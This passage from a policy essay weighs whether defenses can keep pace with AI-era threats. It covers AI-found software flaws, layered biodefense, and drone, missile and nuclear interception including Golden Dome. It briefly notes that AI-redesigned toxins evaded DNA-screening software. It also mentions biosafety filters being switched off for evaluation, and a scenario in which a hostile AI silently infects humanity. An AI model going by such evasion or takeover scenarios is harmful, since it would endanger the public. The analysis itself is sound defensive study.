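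Mathematical proof could make that second condition more realistic. For some programs, developers can prove that certain kinds of flaw are absent, so no future attacker can find one, however good their AI is. The proof covers only the properties the developers wrote down, and it does not stop an employee from giving a password to a stranger. A proof would still be the kind of lasting gain that Bono's model favors, because attackers cannot weaken it by studying it.

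Developers also have to repair the flaws they find. PHP's developers saw signs of the problem in 2024 but did not repair it for two years, so a perfect search would have helped them only if it had also shown how serious the problem was. Repairs can also be incomplete. A month after the emergency release, Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported a related flaw that reopened the same line of attack. An enormous amount of code already in use was written before these tools existed, and it is too late to search that code before release.

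Even if Buterin is right about new software in the 2030s, he could be wrong about the years before it replaces old software, when AI may uncover old flaws faster than people can repair them. Governments can shorten this period by paying maintainers, replacing equipment that no longer gets updates and requiring manufacturers to support what they sell. In a modest example of what funding can do, the PHP Foundation says several people could not have worked on the repair full time without its money.

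### Repairing software across borders

The repair that PHP's maintainers released protected servers in China as well as in the United States, and it threatened nobody. Officials in several countries, including the United States and Japan, urged companies to install it. Competing companies in different countries had kept the flaw secret for most of ten weeks with no common authority over them. This gives some support to the idea that separate states can protect themselves through voluntary cooperation.

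In the last days, one mistake and one alleged breach of the agreement spoiled the plan, and nobody had the authority to prevent either. Krazit (2026) writes in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the process was in some ways a model but broke down "at the moment of truth". OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds, which lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. Such rules may work among companies that need one another's trust, but they are harder to apply to an intelligence agency that finds a flaw and would rather keep it for its own use.

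The search for flaws also depends heavily on a few American companies, which fits poorly with Buterin's wish to avoid concentrated power. OpenAI restricts access to its most capable cybersecurity models and has committed $1 billion to subsidized access for defenders with few resources. The restrictions keep the models from some attackers, but they also let OpenAI decide who can search their own software first. A government that does not trust American companies to warn it about flaws in time has a reason to build its own models, which it could also use to look for flaws in other countries' systems.

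## Can biodefense stop an engineered pandemic?

A single unrepaired flaw can defeat the defenders of a computer system, but defenders against a contagious disease can let some infections through and still stop an outbreak. Their main goal is to get the reproduction number, the average number of people one infected person infects, below one and keep it there. If the number is 3, one case leads to 3 more, then 9, then 27, and the thirteenth round adds about 1.6 million. If it is 0.8, a thousand cases lead to 800, then 640, and the outbreak dies out after about 5,000 cases in all.

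AI speeds up the parts of biodefense that people can do on a computer, such as designing a molecule or reading a genetic sequence. It helps much less with the parts that depend on volunteers, factories, electricians or public consent.

### Screening DNA orders

Biologists routinely order custom DNA from companies. A company that screens its orders checks who the customer is and compares the requested sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Screening can stop an attack before anyone falls ill.

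In the best-known test of screening DNA orders, 36 of 38 companies filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, cites this MIT study in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) and adds that no federal rule in the United States required companies to screen. Even if 37 had refused, a determined buyer could have gone to the last one. Screening therefore protects people only if nearly every seller does it, including sellers abroad, and it does nothing about laboratories that own DNA-making machines.

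AI helps both attackers and defenders. Screening programs mostly look for sequences that resemble known threats, but AI can design proteins that do the same job with an unfamiliar sequence. Microsoft researchers showed in 2025 that redesigned toxins could evade the programs companies were using. They then helped write a patch that caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Fourth Eon Biosecurity is building a system that instead predicts what a sequence would do, whatever it resembles, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* (2026). Fourth Eon is one of the first members of Rosalind Biodefense, a program that gives selected organizations sponsored access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences research model.

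AI companies can also refuse to help an attacker. Anthropic runs a second program alongside its models to block answers useful for making biological weapons, which for some models makes up close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users. Amodei worries that companies will drop such filters to save money, since nothing requires them to keep the filters running. A survey of 375 specialized AI tools for biology found that only 3 percent had any safeguards.

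### Detecting an outbreak early

People shed viruses into sewage, often before they feel ill. In 2022 routine sewage tests in London found poliovirus before any doctor in the city had reported a case of paralysis, and health authorities offered booster vaccines to children aged one to nine. But poliovirus was already known, and the testers were looking for it. Buterin points out that the usual laboratory method, PCR, cannot find a virus that nobody has seen before, because it copies genetic sequences that scientists have specified in advance.

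Metagenomic sequencing can detect a new virus because it reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample. Its weakness is that nearly all of those fragments come from bacteria, food and harmless viruses. Suppose that when 1 percent of a city has caught a new virus in the past week, one in every ten million fragments in the city's sewage comes from that virus. A laboratory that reads a billion fragments would expect to see 100 from the virus. If only 0.01 percent had caught it, the laboratory would expect to see one, which it could easily miss.

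On these invented figures, reading ten times as many fragments would reveal the outbreak when a tenth as many people had caught it. If infections double every three days, the extra sequencing would reveal it about ten days earlier. That matters most for a disease that spreads without obvious symptoms, because patients with obvious symptoms would alert doctors anyway.

AI can help pick out the few genetic fragments in sewage that come from a new and dangerous pathogen, and it can reduce false alarms. People still have to collect the sewage and pay for the sequencing, and officials must be willing to act on a computer's warning about a disease that has not yet put anyone in the hospital.

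### Cleaning the air

Ventilation replaces indoor air, filters remove particles from it, and ultraviolet light disables airborne microbes. Ordinary germicidal lamps can hurt skin and eyes, so people have to stay out of the beam. Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a shorter wavelength of about 222 nanometers, and the dead outer layer of the skin and the film of tears over the eye absorb most of it. Far-UVC lamps can therefore shine into occupied rooms, though they also create a little ozone, and scientists have less evidence about the effects of decades of exposure.

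In a 2022 laboratory study, Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported that five far-UVC lamps in a room-sized chamber reduced airborne bacteria by 98 percent, equivalent to the effect of 184 extra air changes per hour. They kept the light within American exposure guidelines for skin.

Results in real buildings are more modest. A randomized trial in South Australian nursing homes, published in 2025, tested germicidal ultraviolet units in shared areas. In the main comparison, respiratory infections were slightly less common with the units, but the difference could have been due to chance. Residents also spend time in their bedrooms and in close contact with staff, where a unit in the dining room doesn't help, so the trial is a better guide to the effects of partial installation than of full installation.

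There is also a mathematical reason why cleaner air may disappoint. In the standard model of airborne infection, named after William Wells and Richard Riley,

chance of infection = 1 − exp(−dose)

where a dose of 1 gives a person a 63 percent chance of infection. Clean air that cuts a dose of 0.1 to a quarter reduces the chance from 9.5 percent to 2.5 percent, almost the full fourfold improvement. If the original dose is 4, the same cleaning reduces the chance from 98 percent only to 63 percent. Cleaner air therefore helps least where people spend hours in a crowded room with a very contagious disease.

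Air filters and ultraviolet lamps work against any airborne pathogen, including one that nobody has identified, and most people don't have to do anything once the equipment is installed. But somebody has to buy it, install it in schools, trains and offices, and replace it when it wears out. AI might help engineers decide where to put it, but that is a small part of the job.

### Respirators

A respirator is a mask that seals against the face so that the wearer breathes through the filter, not around it. The common N95 must stop at least 95 percent of particles in a standard test. Researchers at the University of Maryland found in 2024 that one N95 model blocked 98 percent of the virus exhaled by infected volunteers.

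People have to wear them, however. In a trial across 600 Bangladeshi villages during the Covid pandemic, Jason Abaluck and colleagues gave out cloth and surgical masks and promoted their use. Proper mask wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and confirmed infections with symptoms fell by about 9 percent. The trial shows how much less protection masks can provide in the field than in the laboratory. It is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone wore a good respirator during a deadlier outbreak, because the masks were less protective than respirators and most villagers still went without.

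AI adds little to protective equipment as a layer of biodefense. A government can buy reusable respirators today and store them for nurses, power-plant operators and food workers, so these workers would have protection on the first day of an outbreak.

### Vaccines and antibodies

Moderna designed its Covid vaccine quickly, and design took little of the total time. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on about January 11, 2020, and Moderna and its government partners had settled on a vaccine design two days later. American regulators authorized the vaccine on December 18, about 340 days after the sequence was published. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only two of those days. Most of the remaining time went to testing the vaccine for safety and effectiveness and building up production.

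Vaccines for some other diseases are harder to design than those for Covid. Scientists have searched for an HIV vaccine for four decades without success, and an attacker might choose or create a pathogen that poses a similar difficulty. AI could help a great deal with designing vaccines against such pathogens. It could also save time later by producing better candidates, so that fewer fail in trials.

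The latest evidence of faster design comes from work on binders, proteins that attach to a chosen target. A binder that attaches to the right part of a virus can stop it from entering cells, as many antibodies do. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported laboratory evidence of binding across five targets for proteins based on the models' designs. UA.News, summarizing a report in Nature, put the share of designs that bound at about 11 percent. If the same rate held for a new virus, and each design succeeded or failed independently, testing 20 designs would give a laboratory about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that bound. The laboratory would then have to show that the protein blocks infection, lasts long enough in the body and is safe, and someone would have to manufacture it.

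Rosalind Biodefense is meant to help with some of these later steps. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory combines AI with simulations and laboratory tests to choose promising treatments and vaccines. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine development, will use GPT-Rosalind as it tries to have a vaccine ready 100 days after a new threat appears. A companion plan, OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, also aims for earlier detection and faster countermeasures. These are grants of access and statements of intent, and the launch announcement names no vaccine, drug or detector that the program has put into use.

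Even a vaccine ready in 100 days would come too late without other protection. If health officials noticed an outbreak when it had infected 100 people, and infections doubled every five days, there would be about 100 million 100 days later. If clean air, respirators and isolation lengthened the doubling time to 20 days, there would be about 3,200, and a vaccine could still prevent nearly all the harm.

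Ready-made antibodies can protect people within hours, whereas a vaccine needs weeks to build immunity. But antibodies are expensive, and viruses can evolve to escape them. By January 2023, new variants had escaped every virus-targeting antibody that American regulators had authorized against Covid. AI could design replacements quickly, but each would still need testing and production. People also have to accept what scientists offer them. Buterin thinks compulsory distancing and vaccination during Covid led to a political backlash whose effects may last for decades.

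### Multiplying the layers

Each of these layers leaks, but their effects multiply. Buterin suggests that better air could reduce the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, that infected people who learn of it immediately and quarantine could reduce it by a factor of 3, and that a general boost to the immune system could reduce it by 1.5. Together,

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18

Measles is among the most contagious diseases known, with a reproduction number of about 15 where nobody is immune. Dividing that by 18 gives 0.83, and because this is below one, even measles would die out. An attack that infected 1,000 people would lead to about 6,000 infections in all (1,000 divided by 1 − 0.83), which would be terrible for one city but not a pandemic.

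The result assumes that everyone adopts everything. Suppose instead that each measure reaches half its potential: half of the places where people infect one another have clean air, half of infected people learn of it and quarantine, and half of the population gets the immune boost. Clean air then leaves transmission unchanged in half of cases and cuts it to a quarter in the other half, so 62.5 percent remains. The same reasoning leaves 66.7 percent for quarantine and 83.3 percent for the immune boost. If the measures work independently and people mix at random, the combined effect is

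0.625 × 0.667 × 0.833 = 0.347

This reduces the reproduction number by a factor of about 2.9, not 9. A reproduction number of 15 falls to 5.2, and one of 3, roughly that of the original Covid virus, falls to 1.04.

| Share of its potential that each measure reaches | Starting at 3 | Starting at 6 | Starting at 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.9 | 3.7 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 1.04 | 2.1 | 5.2 |
| 75% | 0.49 | 0.98 | 2.5 |
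| 100% | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.83 |

A disease with an initial reproduction number of 3 stops spreading once uptake reaches about 52 percent. One that starts at 15 needs about 97 percent, which no voluntary program is likely to achieve. Buterin imagines a pandemic in a story set in 2042, when filters already clean most indoor air. It fades after 60 percent of people wear masks when a pocket device detects the virus and stay home when they test positive. The story illustrates his hopes and is not a forecast. In the calculation above, 60 percent uptake would stop diseases with an initial reproduction number below about 3.8.

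The three factors are rough guesses. Buterin offers them as an illustration and says they are far from the theoretical limit, but nobody has measured them together in a real population. The factor of 3 for quarantine is especially uncertain because it depends on how much a disease spreads before a test can detect it and on whether people can afford to stay home. The immune boost would need its own trials.

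Assuming that people mix at random is also optimistic. People who refuse one precaution often refuse the others, and they tend to live near people who agree with them. If half of a country adopts every measure, the other half adopts none, and the halves rarely meet, a disease with a reproduction number of 3 still spreads at that rate in the unprotected half. The measures may also overlap. Quarantine moves patients from offices with good filters to homes that may have none, where they could infect their families.

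The calculation also leaves out pathogens that spread by touch, food or insects, which clean air would barely affect, and agents such as anthrax, which harms people the attacker exposes directly but hardly ever passes between people. It does not include the time needed to install equipment. It covers only how far a disease spreads, so the result is the same for a cold as for an equally contagious disease that kills half its victims.

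### Does biology favor the attacker?

Amodei expects only limited help from biological defenses. He argues that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require many people to organize quickly, and much of the damage happens before they can. He concludes that preventing attacks will be the main defense until better technology shifts the balance toward defense. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) likewise argues that cures would lag behind new threats, and notes that many viruses still have no cure.

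Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND set out the case more fully in 2025. Turner (2025), in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, summarizes their five asymmetries, four of which favor the attacker:

- Pathogens multiply much faster than people can develop, approve and distribute a vaccine.
- A pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to make, while vaccines, stockpiles and response teams cost billions.
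- Attackers can pick one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or an engineered variant, and choose when and where to release it. Defenders have to prepare for all of them.
- Attackers can fail and try again, but one defensive failure could be a catastrophe.

Defenders have better access to money, laboratories and open science than attackers do. This advantage could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI supplies expertise. Amodei reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that a newer OpenAI model beat every model the group had tested before on three of its four tests of biological knowledge. The model also did well at protein-design work, which vaccine laboratories need too. SecureBio ran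 these tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, so they measure what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user can get from it.

Much of the attacker's advantage exists because defenders rely on measures that target a particular pathogen and start after its release. An air filter already in the ceiling works from the first hour, whichever of the 1,500 pathogens the attacker picked. It also changes the cost comparison, because it would reduce colds and influenza every winter even without an attack, whereas a stockpiled smallpox vaccine does nothing until smallpox returns. If protection already holds the reproduction number below one, a successful release causes a limited outbreak, so defenders can survive some failures. Turner therefore recommends tools that work against many pathogens, along with faster vaccine approval and better control of DNA synthesis.

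This reply depends on protection that few buildings have. Buterin addresses the problem in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a hostile AI silently infects most of humanity in 2030. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by then, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and filters in people's buildings. This is a good objection to a scenario in which only the attacker's technology improves, but it is less reassuring about the next few years, when AI may be able to help a terrorist design an attack before it can install these defenses. Buterin concedes that a full biological war fought with AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did. His case also doesn't cover mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules.

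He also says the defense works only if some local authorities are outside the attacker's control, the attacker can't hack every country's defenses at once, and the public still wants to protect itself. Networked air sensors would introduce the patch gap, unlike a filter with an ordinary switch.

Amodei observes that people with the skill to make a biological weapon have usually had good careers and a lot to lose, while the people most eager to kill at random have lacked that skill, which AI could supply. Another reply is that such people may still not want a weapon that takes months of patient work, could infect them and can't be aimed. Amodei considers this the best objection he knows but calls it flimsy protection, since a single attack would be enough, and he is right that a defense plan shouldn't depend on it. It does suggest that attempts could stay rare for some time after they become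 possible, which would give defenders longer to put in place the layers of defense that are slow to install.

### Protecting one side or everyone

Most biodefense also protects people abroad. A country that keeps the reproduction number below one exports few infections, and one that detects an outbreak early can warn others if it is willing to. Amodei is generally skeptical of international cooperation on AI but sees some chance of agreement here, because even dictatorships don't want large bioterrorist attacks.

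Vaccines can have the opposite effect if only one side has them. Like the walls that made Stateground's biological weapons usable, they can let an attacker release a disease without fear of infecting its own people. Suppose a government would gain 10 from an attack but lose 100 when the disease spread back to its own population. If it secretly vaccinated 95 percent of its people and its loss fell in proportion, it would lose only 5 and come out ahead. If the target country had the same vaccine, the attacker would have little to gain.

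Other governments may be unable to tell why a state is vaccinating. In December 2002 the United States announced that it would vaccinate soldiers against smallpox, a disease eradicated more than twenty years earlier, because it feared that Iraq might have kept the virus. The purpose was defensive, but a state planning to release smallpox would also have vaccinated its soldiers first. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention permits protective work but has no inspectors to check what that work is. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous biological weapons program, partly under the cover of civilian research.

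American defense researchers are still working out how AI changes biodefense. Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026), in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, warn that using AI for both defense and attack complicates older ideas about arms races and stability. The military continues to plan for deterrence as well as protection, as National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence* (2026) shows.

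One-sided protection could also arise without anyone planning it. A year after regulators first approved Covid vaccines, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. If rich states fit their buildings with filters and lamps and poor ones can't, the rich will have less to fear from a contagious weapon, including one of their own. Paying for protection abroad would reduce that danger and leave fewer places where an outbreak could grow.

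Publishing vaccine recipes, as Buterin wants, would help close the gap for known diseases. It would not help against a government that had secretly developed both a pathogen and a vaccine for it, since nobody else would know what to vaccinate against. The intended victims would have to rely on clean air, respirators and early detection until they could make their own vaccine.

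## Can air and missile defense protect territory again?

Herz thought a state could no longer protect its territory because aircraft could fly over its "hard shell". Cheap sensors and interceptors may now restore some of that protection, at least against weapons that do limited damage when they get through.

### Drones and conventional missiles

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities mostly with Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range drones that fly to a target and explode. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that Ukraine stopped 80.2 percent of attacking aircraft and missiles in December 2025 and 90 percent in March 2026. Interceptor drones, small aircraft that chase and destroy Shaheds, contributed to this success. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) report in *A war of drones* that Ukrainian crews flew nearly 55 percent more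 missions with interceptor drones in March than in February.

Russia then switched to jet-powered Shaheds, which are much harder to shoot down. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and a growing share of its drones got through. By late September Ukraine was stopping 55 percent of the jets (Zoria 2026, *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%*). Two months later it was stopping 77 percent of the jets and 91 percent of other drones (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). The months between a new weapon and an adequate defense resemble the patch gap in software. Russia may open another such gap, as President Volodymyr Zelenskyy says captured documents show Russian plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027.

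These are the Ukrainian military's own figures, and the 91 percent includes decoys. Even so, Ukraine remained far from safe. In the last week of November, 255 jet drones and about 70 other drones got past its defenses, and Russia dropped more than 1,600 aerial bombs, according to the Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026). The same site reports that Russian strikes killed 534 civilians in October. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026) lists 2,688 jet Shaheds among the targets shot down that month.

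Ukraine does much worse against ballistic missiles, which rockets carry high into the air before they fall at several times the speed of sound. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) reports 26 interceptions of ballistic and hypersonic missiles from September to November. Independent researchers estimate that Russia launched 331, or about 120 a month. Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was receiving only 12 interceptors a month for its American Patriot systems, its main protection against such missiles. The low interception rate is therefore probably due more to a shortage of interceptors than to the failure of those Ukraine fired.

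Ukraine builds its own interceptor drones but needs US permission to receive Patriots, even from other European countries. The Pentagon was reportedly delaying about 60 of them, including some that European governments had already paid for. A country that is the only supplier of a defense can protect its allies, but it also gains power over them. Buterin wants defensive technology to avoid this kind of dependence.

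Israel has had more success against ballistic missiles, with a smaller territory to defend and a great deal of American help. It reported stopping 86 percent of Iran's missiles and 99 percent of its drones in their twelve-day war of June 2025, according to FDD (2025), a Washington research institute. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* describes interception rates in the longer war of 2026 as high but not perfect. Some attacks caused casualties and extensive damage to bases, but they did not stop American and allied operations.

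Interception rates depend heavily on what people count. In April 2024 Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel, and only about ten hit their targets. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) explains that about half of the missiles failed by themselves and perhaps ten more missed, so the defenders intercepted only 60 to 80 percent of those that kept flying. Counting every missile that didn't hit its target as an interception would put the rate above 90 percent. For Israel's Iron Dome, which stops short-range rockets, counting every launch makes the defense look worse than it is. Iron Dome destroys 80 to 90 percent of the rockets it fires at but only 40 to 45 percent of all those launched, since its operators ignore rockets heading for empty ground.

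### What an interception costs

Cost exchange is the price of an interception compared with the price of the weapon it stops. JINSA's *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War* (2025) estimates that Iran fired 574 medium-range missiles in June 2025, worth $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion in all, or $1.9 million to $11.5 million each. An Israeli Arrow interceptor costs up to $3 million, and an American THAAD interceptor about $12.7 million, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Exhaustion and Inflection*.

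A defender might fire two interceptors at each missile to be safer. Two Arrows cost $6 million, about three times the price of the missile on the low estimate and half its price on the high one. Two THAADs cost $25.4 million, between 2 and 13 times the price of the missile. Two Arrows might therefore cost less than an expensive missile, but two THAADs would cost more than the missile on either estimate.

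This cost comparison leaves out the value of what the interceptor protects. Firing $6 million worth of Arrows at a $2 million missile is worthwhile if the missile would have destroyed a power station. JINSA also calculates that Iran spent between $18 million and $115 million for each of its roughly 57 hits on populated areas, so the attack was expensive too. The relative cost of missiles and interceptors matters most in a long war, when both sides have to keep buying more of them.

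The cost of air defense can depend heavily on the choice of interceptor. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukraine's top war charity names only way to save* that downing one jet Shahed costs between $2,000 and $4 million, depending on the method. Downing the 2,688 jet Shaheds that Ukraine stopped in October would therefore have cost $5.4 million with the cheapest method and $10.8 billion with the most expensive. The figures come from a charity that favors interceptor drones, and the low one probably leaves out missed attempts, radar and crews. But even at ten times that cost, the drones would be far cheaper than missiles. After American forces used up billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days in early 2026, American officials asked to buy Ukrainian interceptors that cost about $1,000 (Livingstone, 2026, *These are Ukraine's $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*).

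However much money a defender has, it can fire only the interceptors already in stock, a limit called magazine depth. American forces fired more than 200 THAAD interceptors to defend Israel in the 2026 war, about half their stock, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The Pentagon had planned to buy only 32 that year, and at that rate replacing 200 would take more than six years. Estimates of the remaining stock vary. i24NEWS's *US has used "virtually all" long-range precision missiles in the Iran war* (2026) cites a CSIS estimate of fewer than 278, down from 452, while the Payne Institute's *US Burned Through Up to 80% of THAAD Missiles in Iran War* (2026) gives a figure that would leave about 90. Intercepting missiles fired at Israel therefore left the United States with fewer interceptors to defend anyone else.

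A defender can also be saturated, meaning that it has plenty of interceptors but can't use them fast enough. If a battery can guide eight interceptors at once and assigns two to each target, it can engage four missiles at a time, and an attacker who sends six together can expect at least two to get through.

High-power lasers would ease the supply problem, because each shot uses only electricity. Israel received its first operational one, Iron Beam, at the end of 2025, and the United States has put smaller lasers on some ships and tested others in the Middle East. The American Physical Society notes that dust, moisture and turbulence weaken the beam, and that a laser must stay on even a small drone for several seconds. Enough drones arriving together can therefore still overwhelm a laser. Suppose it reaches 5 kilometers and needs 5 seconds for each drone. Propeller drones flying at 180 kilometers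 an hour would be in range for 100 seconds, long enough for the laser to destroy 20. Jet drones flying at 500 kilometers an hour would be in range for 36 seconds, long enough for it to destroy only seven.

### What AI adds

AI can help defenders notice an attack sooner. Ukraine listens for drones with thousands of microphones on poles, and software combines what they pick up to estimate each drone's path. Better software can tell a drone from a truck or a flock of birds and recommend which weapon to use, so crews do not fire a $4 million missile at a foam decoy.

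Targeting may offer more room for improvement. The Ukrainian business site Delo.ua reports that more than half of over 300 interceptor-drone crews examined in 2026 had not shot down any attack drones all year. Some crews may have served where few drones flew, but a pilot who steers by video also has little time to hit a fast target at night. An interceptor that steers itself over the last few hundred meters would depend less on the pilot's skill and would help most against jets. One operator could also direct several of these interceptors at once.

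AI may shorten the time it takes to design a new interceptor, but factories still have to obtain motors, batteries and explosives. Attackers can use the same tools to design drones that change course or recognize their targets without a radio link that defenders can jam. Ukraine's experience in 2026 suggests that the side that adapts first gains an advantage for a few months, and the attacker usually chooses when to change.

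Ukraine cannot yet stop most ballistic missiles or protect its front-line towns, but it has made drone attacks much less effective. In Deudney's terms, this reduces violence interdependence, because Russia has to send many more drones to do the same harm.

### A thousand nuclear warheads

The main argument for union is the threat of nuclear weapons, and stopping them requires far better defenses. A defense that intercepts 95 percent of 1,000 warheads lets 50 through. The American Physical Society estimates that a single warhead could kill a million people in a large city. The defense would have to intercept 99.9 percent to let through only one warhead on average, and there would still be a 63 percent chance that at least one got through.

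| Share intercepted | Expected to arrive out of 1,000 | Chance that none of 1,000 arrives | Expected to arrive out of 20 | Chance that none of 20 arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | almost 0 | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 50 | almost 0 | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 10 | 0.004% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 37% | 0.02 | 98% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 90% | 0.002 | 99.8% |

The table assumes that interceptions, like the layers in Lohn's basic model, succeed or fail independently.

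The American Physical Society studied whether the United States could stop a much smaller attack, of one to ten intercontinental missiles from North Korea. It did not consider attacks by Russia or China, whose forces would be harder to stop. It concluded that American defenses have little ability to stop even the North Korean attack, and that this will probably remain true for 15 years. The United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense since 1957.

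The existing national system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which try to hit warheads in space. They succeeded in 11 of 20 tests, all held under favorable conditions. If that record reflected the true chance of a hit, and attempts were independent, four interceptors would stop a warhead 96 percent of the time. At four interceptors per target, the system could engage 11 targets. The Pentagon's testing office says the system has some ability to stop a few missiles that use simple countermeasures.

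Decoys invalidate this calculation. In space there is no air to slow light objects, so a balloon of metal-coated plastic flies along the same path as a warhead. An attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. If one missile releases a warhead and nine convincing decoys, the defender needs 40 interceptors to fire four at each object, which is nearly the whole stock. The atmosphere strips the balloons away only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes. Interceptors that wait that long can protect a single city or base, but not a country.

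AI could help by combining radar and infrared measurements to pick out the warhead. But if two balloons look the same to every sensor, no algorithm can tell them apart. Attackers could also explode a warhead high above the atmosphere. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometers up creates a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometers wide, and many radars cannot detect objects through it.

Defenders could avoid the decoys by hitting a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases anything. The engines burn for only three to five minutes on most missiles, and for less on some that use solid fuel. An interceptor based on land or at sea would usually have to launch within about 500 kilometers of where it would hit the missile, less than a minute after the missile's launch is detected. Interceptors in orbit could get closer, but each spends most of its time over the wrong part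 of the Earth. The number needed in orbit to keep one in range is called the absentee ratio, which FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) treats as the central concept in planning such a system. The American Physical Society has estimated this ratio for a United States defense against North Korean missiles.

| Type of missile | One missile, fired on almost automatically | Ten at once, fired on almost automatically | Ten at once, with 30 seconds to decide |
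|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid fuel, burns for 289 seconds | 400 | 4,000 | 5,500 |
| Solid fuel, burns for about 170 seconds | 1,600 | 16,000 | 36,000 |

Taking thirty seconds to decide whether to fire would more than double the number of interceptors needed against ten solid-fuel missiles. A government could save money by letting AI decide, but a mistake would send interceptors toward Chinese or Russian territory, perhaps during a crisis.

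An attacker can also go around a missile shield. CBO's *National Cruise Missile Defense* explains that cruise missiles fly close to the ground, where defenses against high-flying warheads are of little use. Russia has developed a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and a country could fire short-range missiles from a ship off the coast. A small group with one bomb might bring it in by truck.

### Golden Dome

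President Donald Trump nevertheless ordered a national shield in January 2025, now called Golden Dome. The Pentagon says it will cost $185 billion. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which advises Congress on spending, estimated in May 2026 that a system matching Trump's order would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. The Pentagon has not published its plans, so the CBO had to invent a design, and the two figures may cover different things.

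The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* describes that design. It puts 7,800 interceptors in orbit so that 20 of them, or one in 390, are always close enough to fire two at each of ten missiles. This layer costs $743 billion, or about $74 billion for each missile it can engage at once. Atmospheric drag brings the satellites down after about five years, so the country would have to build roughly 30,000 of them. Cheaper rockets would save little, since launches account for less than 5 percent of the total cost. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins, 2026) cites a $3.6 trillion estimate from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research group.

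Even the CBO's version of Golden Dome would not stop Russia or China from destroying the United States. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says* quotes the CBO's finding that a full-scale attack by a major power would overwhelm the system. The CBO adds that the system might deter small attacks but encourage large ones, because only a large one could get through.

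Golden Dome has met resistance in Congress. At a hearing on September 29, Senator Angus King said nationwide coverage seemed to be "not in the cards" (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). The program received $24.4 billion in its first year through a special budget procedure that lets the majority party pass spending alone. In November, the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee cut the next request, about $17 billion, in a draft bill and warned that relying on this procedure threatened the program (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump's $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The Space Force still aims to demonstrate interceptors in orbit by 2028.

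### How a shield can make a first strike more tempting

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to remain almost undefended against ballistic missiles. The treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and they soon reduced this to one site. Many people found the idea of limiting defenses perverse. When the American defense secretary Robert McNamara proposed such limits in 1967, the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin replied that defense was moral and offense was not. Buterin's preference for protective technology rests on much the same intuition.

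McNamara reasoned that a limited missile shield helps a country far more when it strikes first than when it is attacked first. Suppose that two rivals have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that can stop 50. If its rival attacks with everything, 950 warheads still arrive. But if the shield's owner attacks first and destroys 95 percent of the rival's warheads on the ground, only 50 remain for retaliation, and the shield may stop them all.

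The rival cannot be sure which of the two it faces. This gives it a reason to launch its missiles in a crisis, before it loses them, and to build more in calmer times. The 1972 treaty was meant to remove both reasons. If each side knew it could retaliate, neither needed to strike first or match every new missile.

The same fear affects relations with China today. The American Physical Society observes that the United States planned to have more interceptors than China would likely have missiles left after an American first strike. China has since begun building what look like several hundred new missile silos, and Russia has announced weapons intended to evade American defenses. The physicists point out that rivals react as soon as a country starts building a shield, even though a shield gives decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect.

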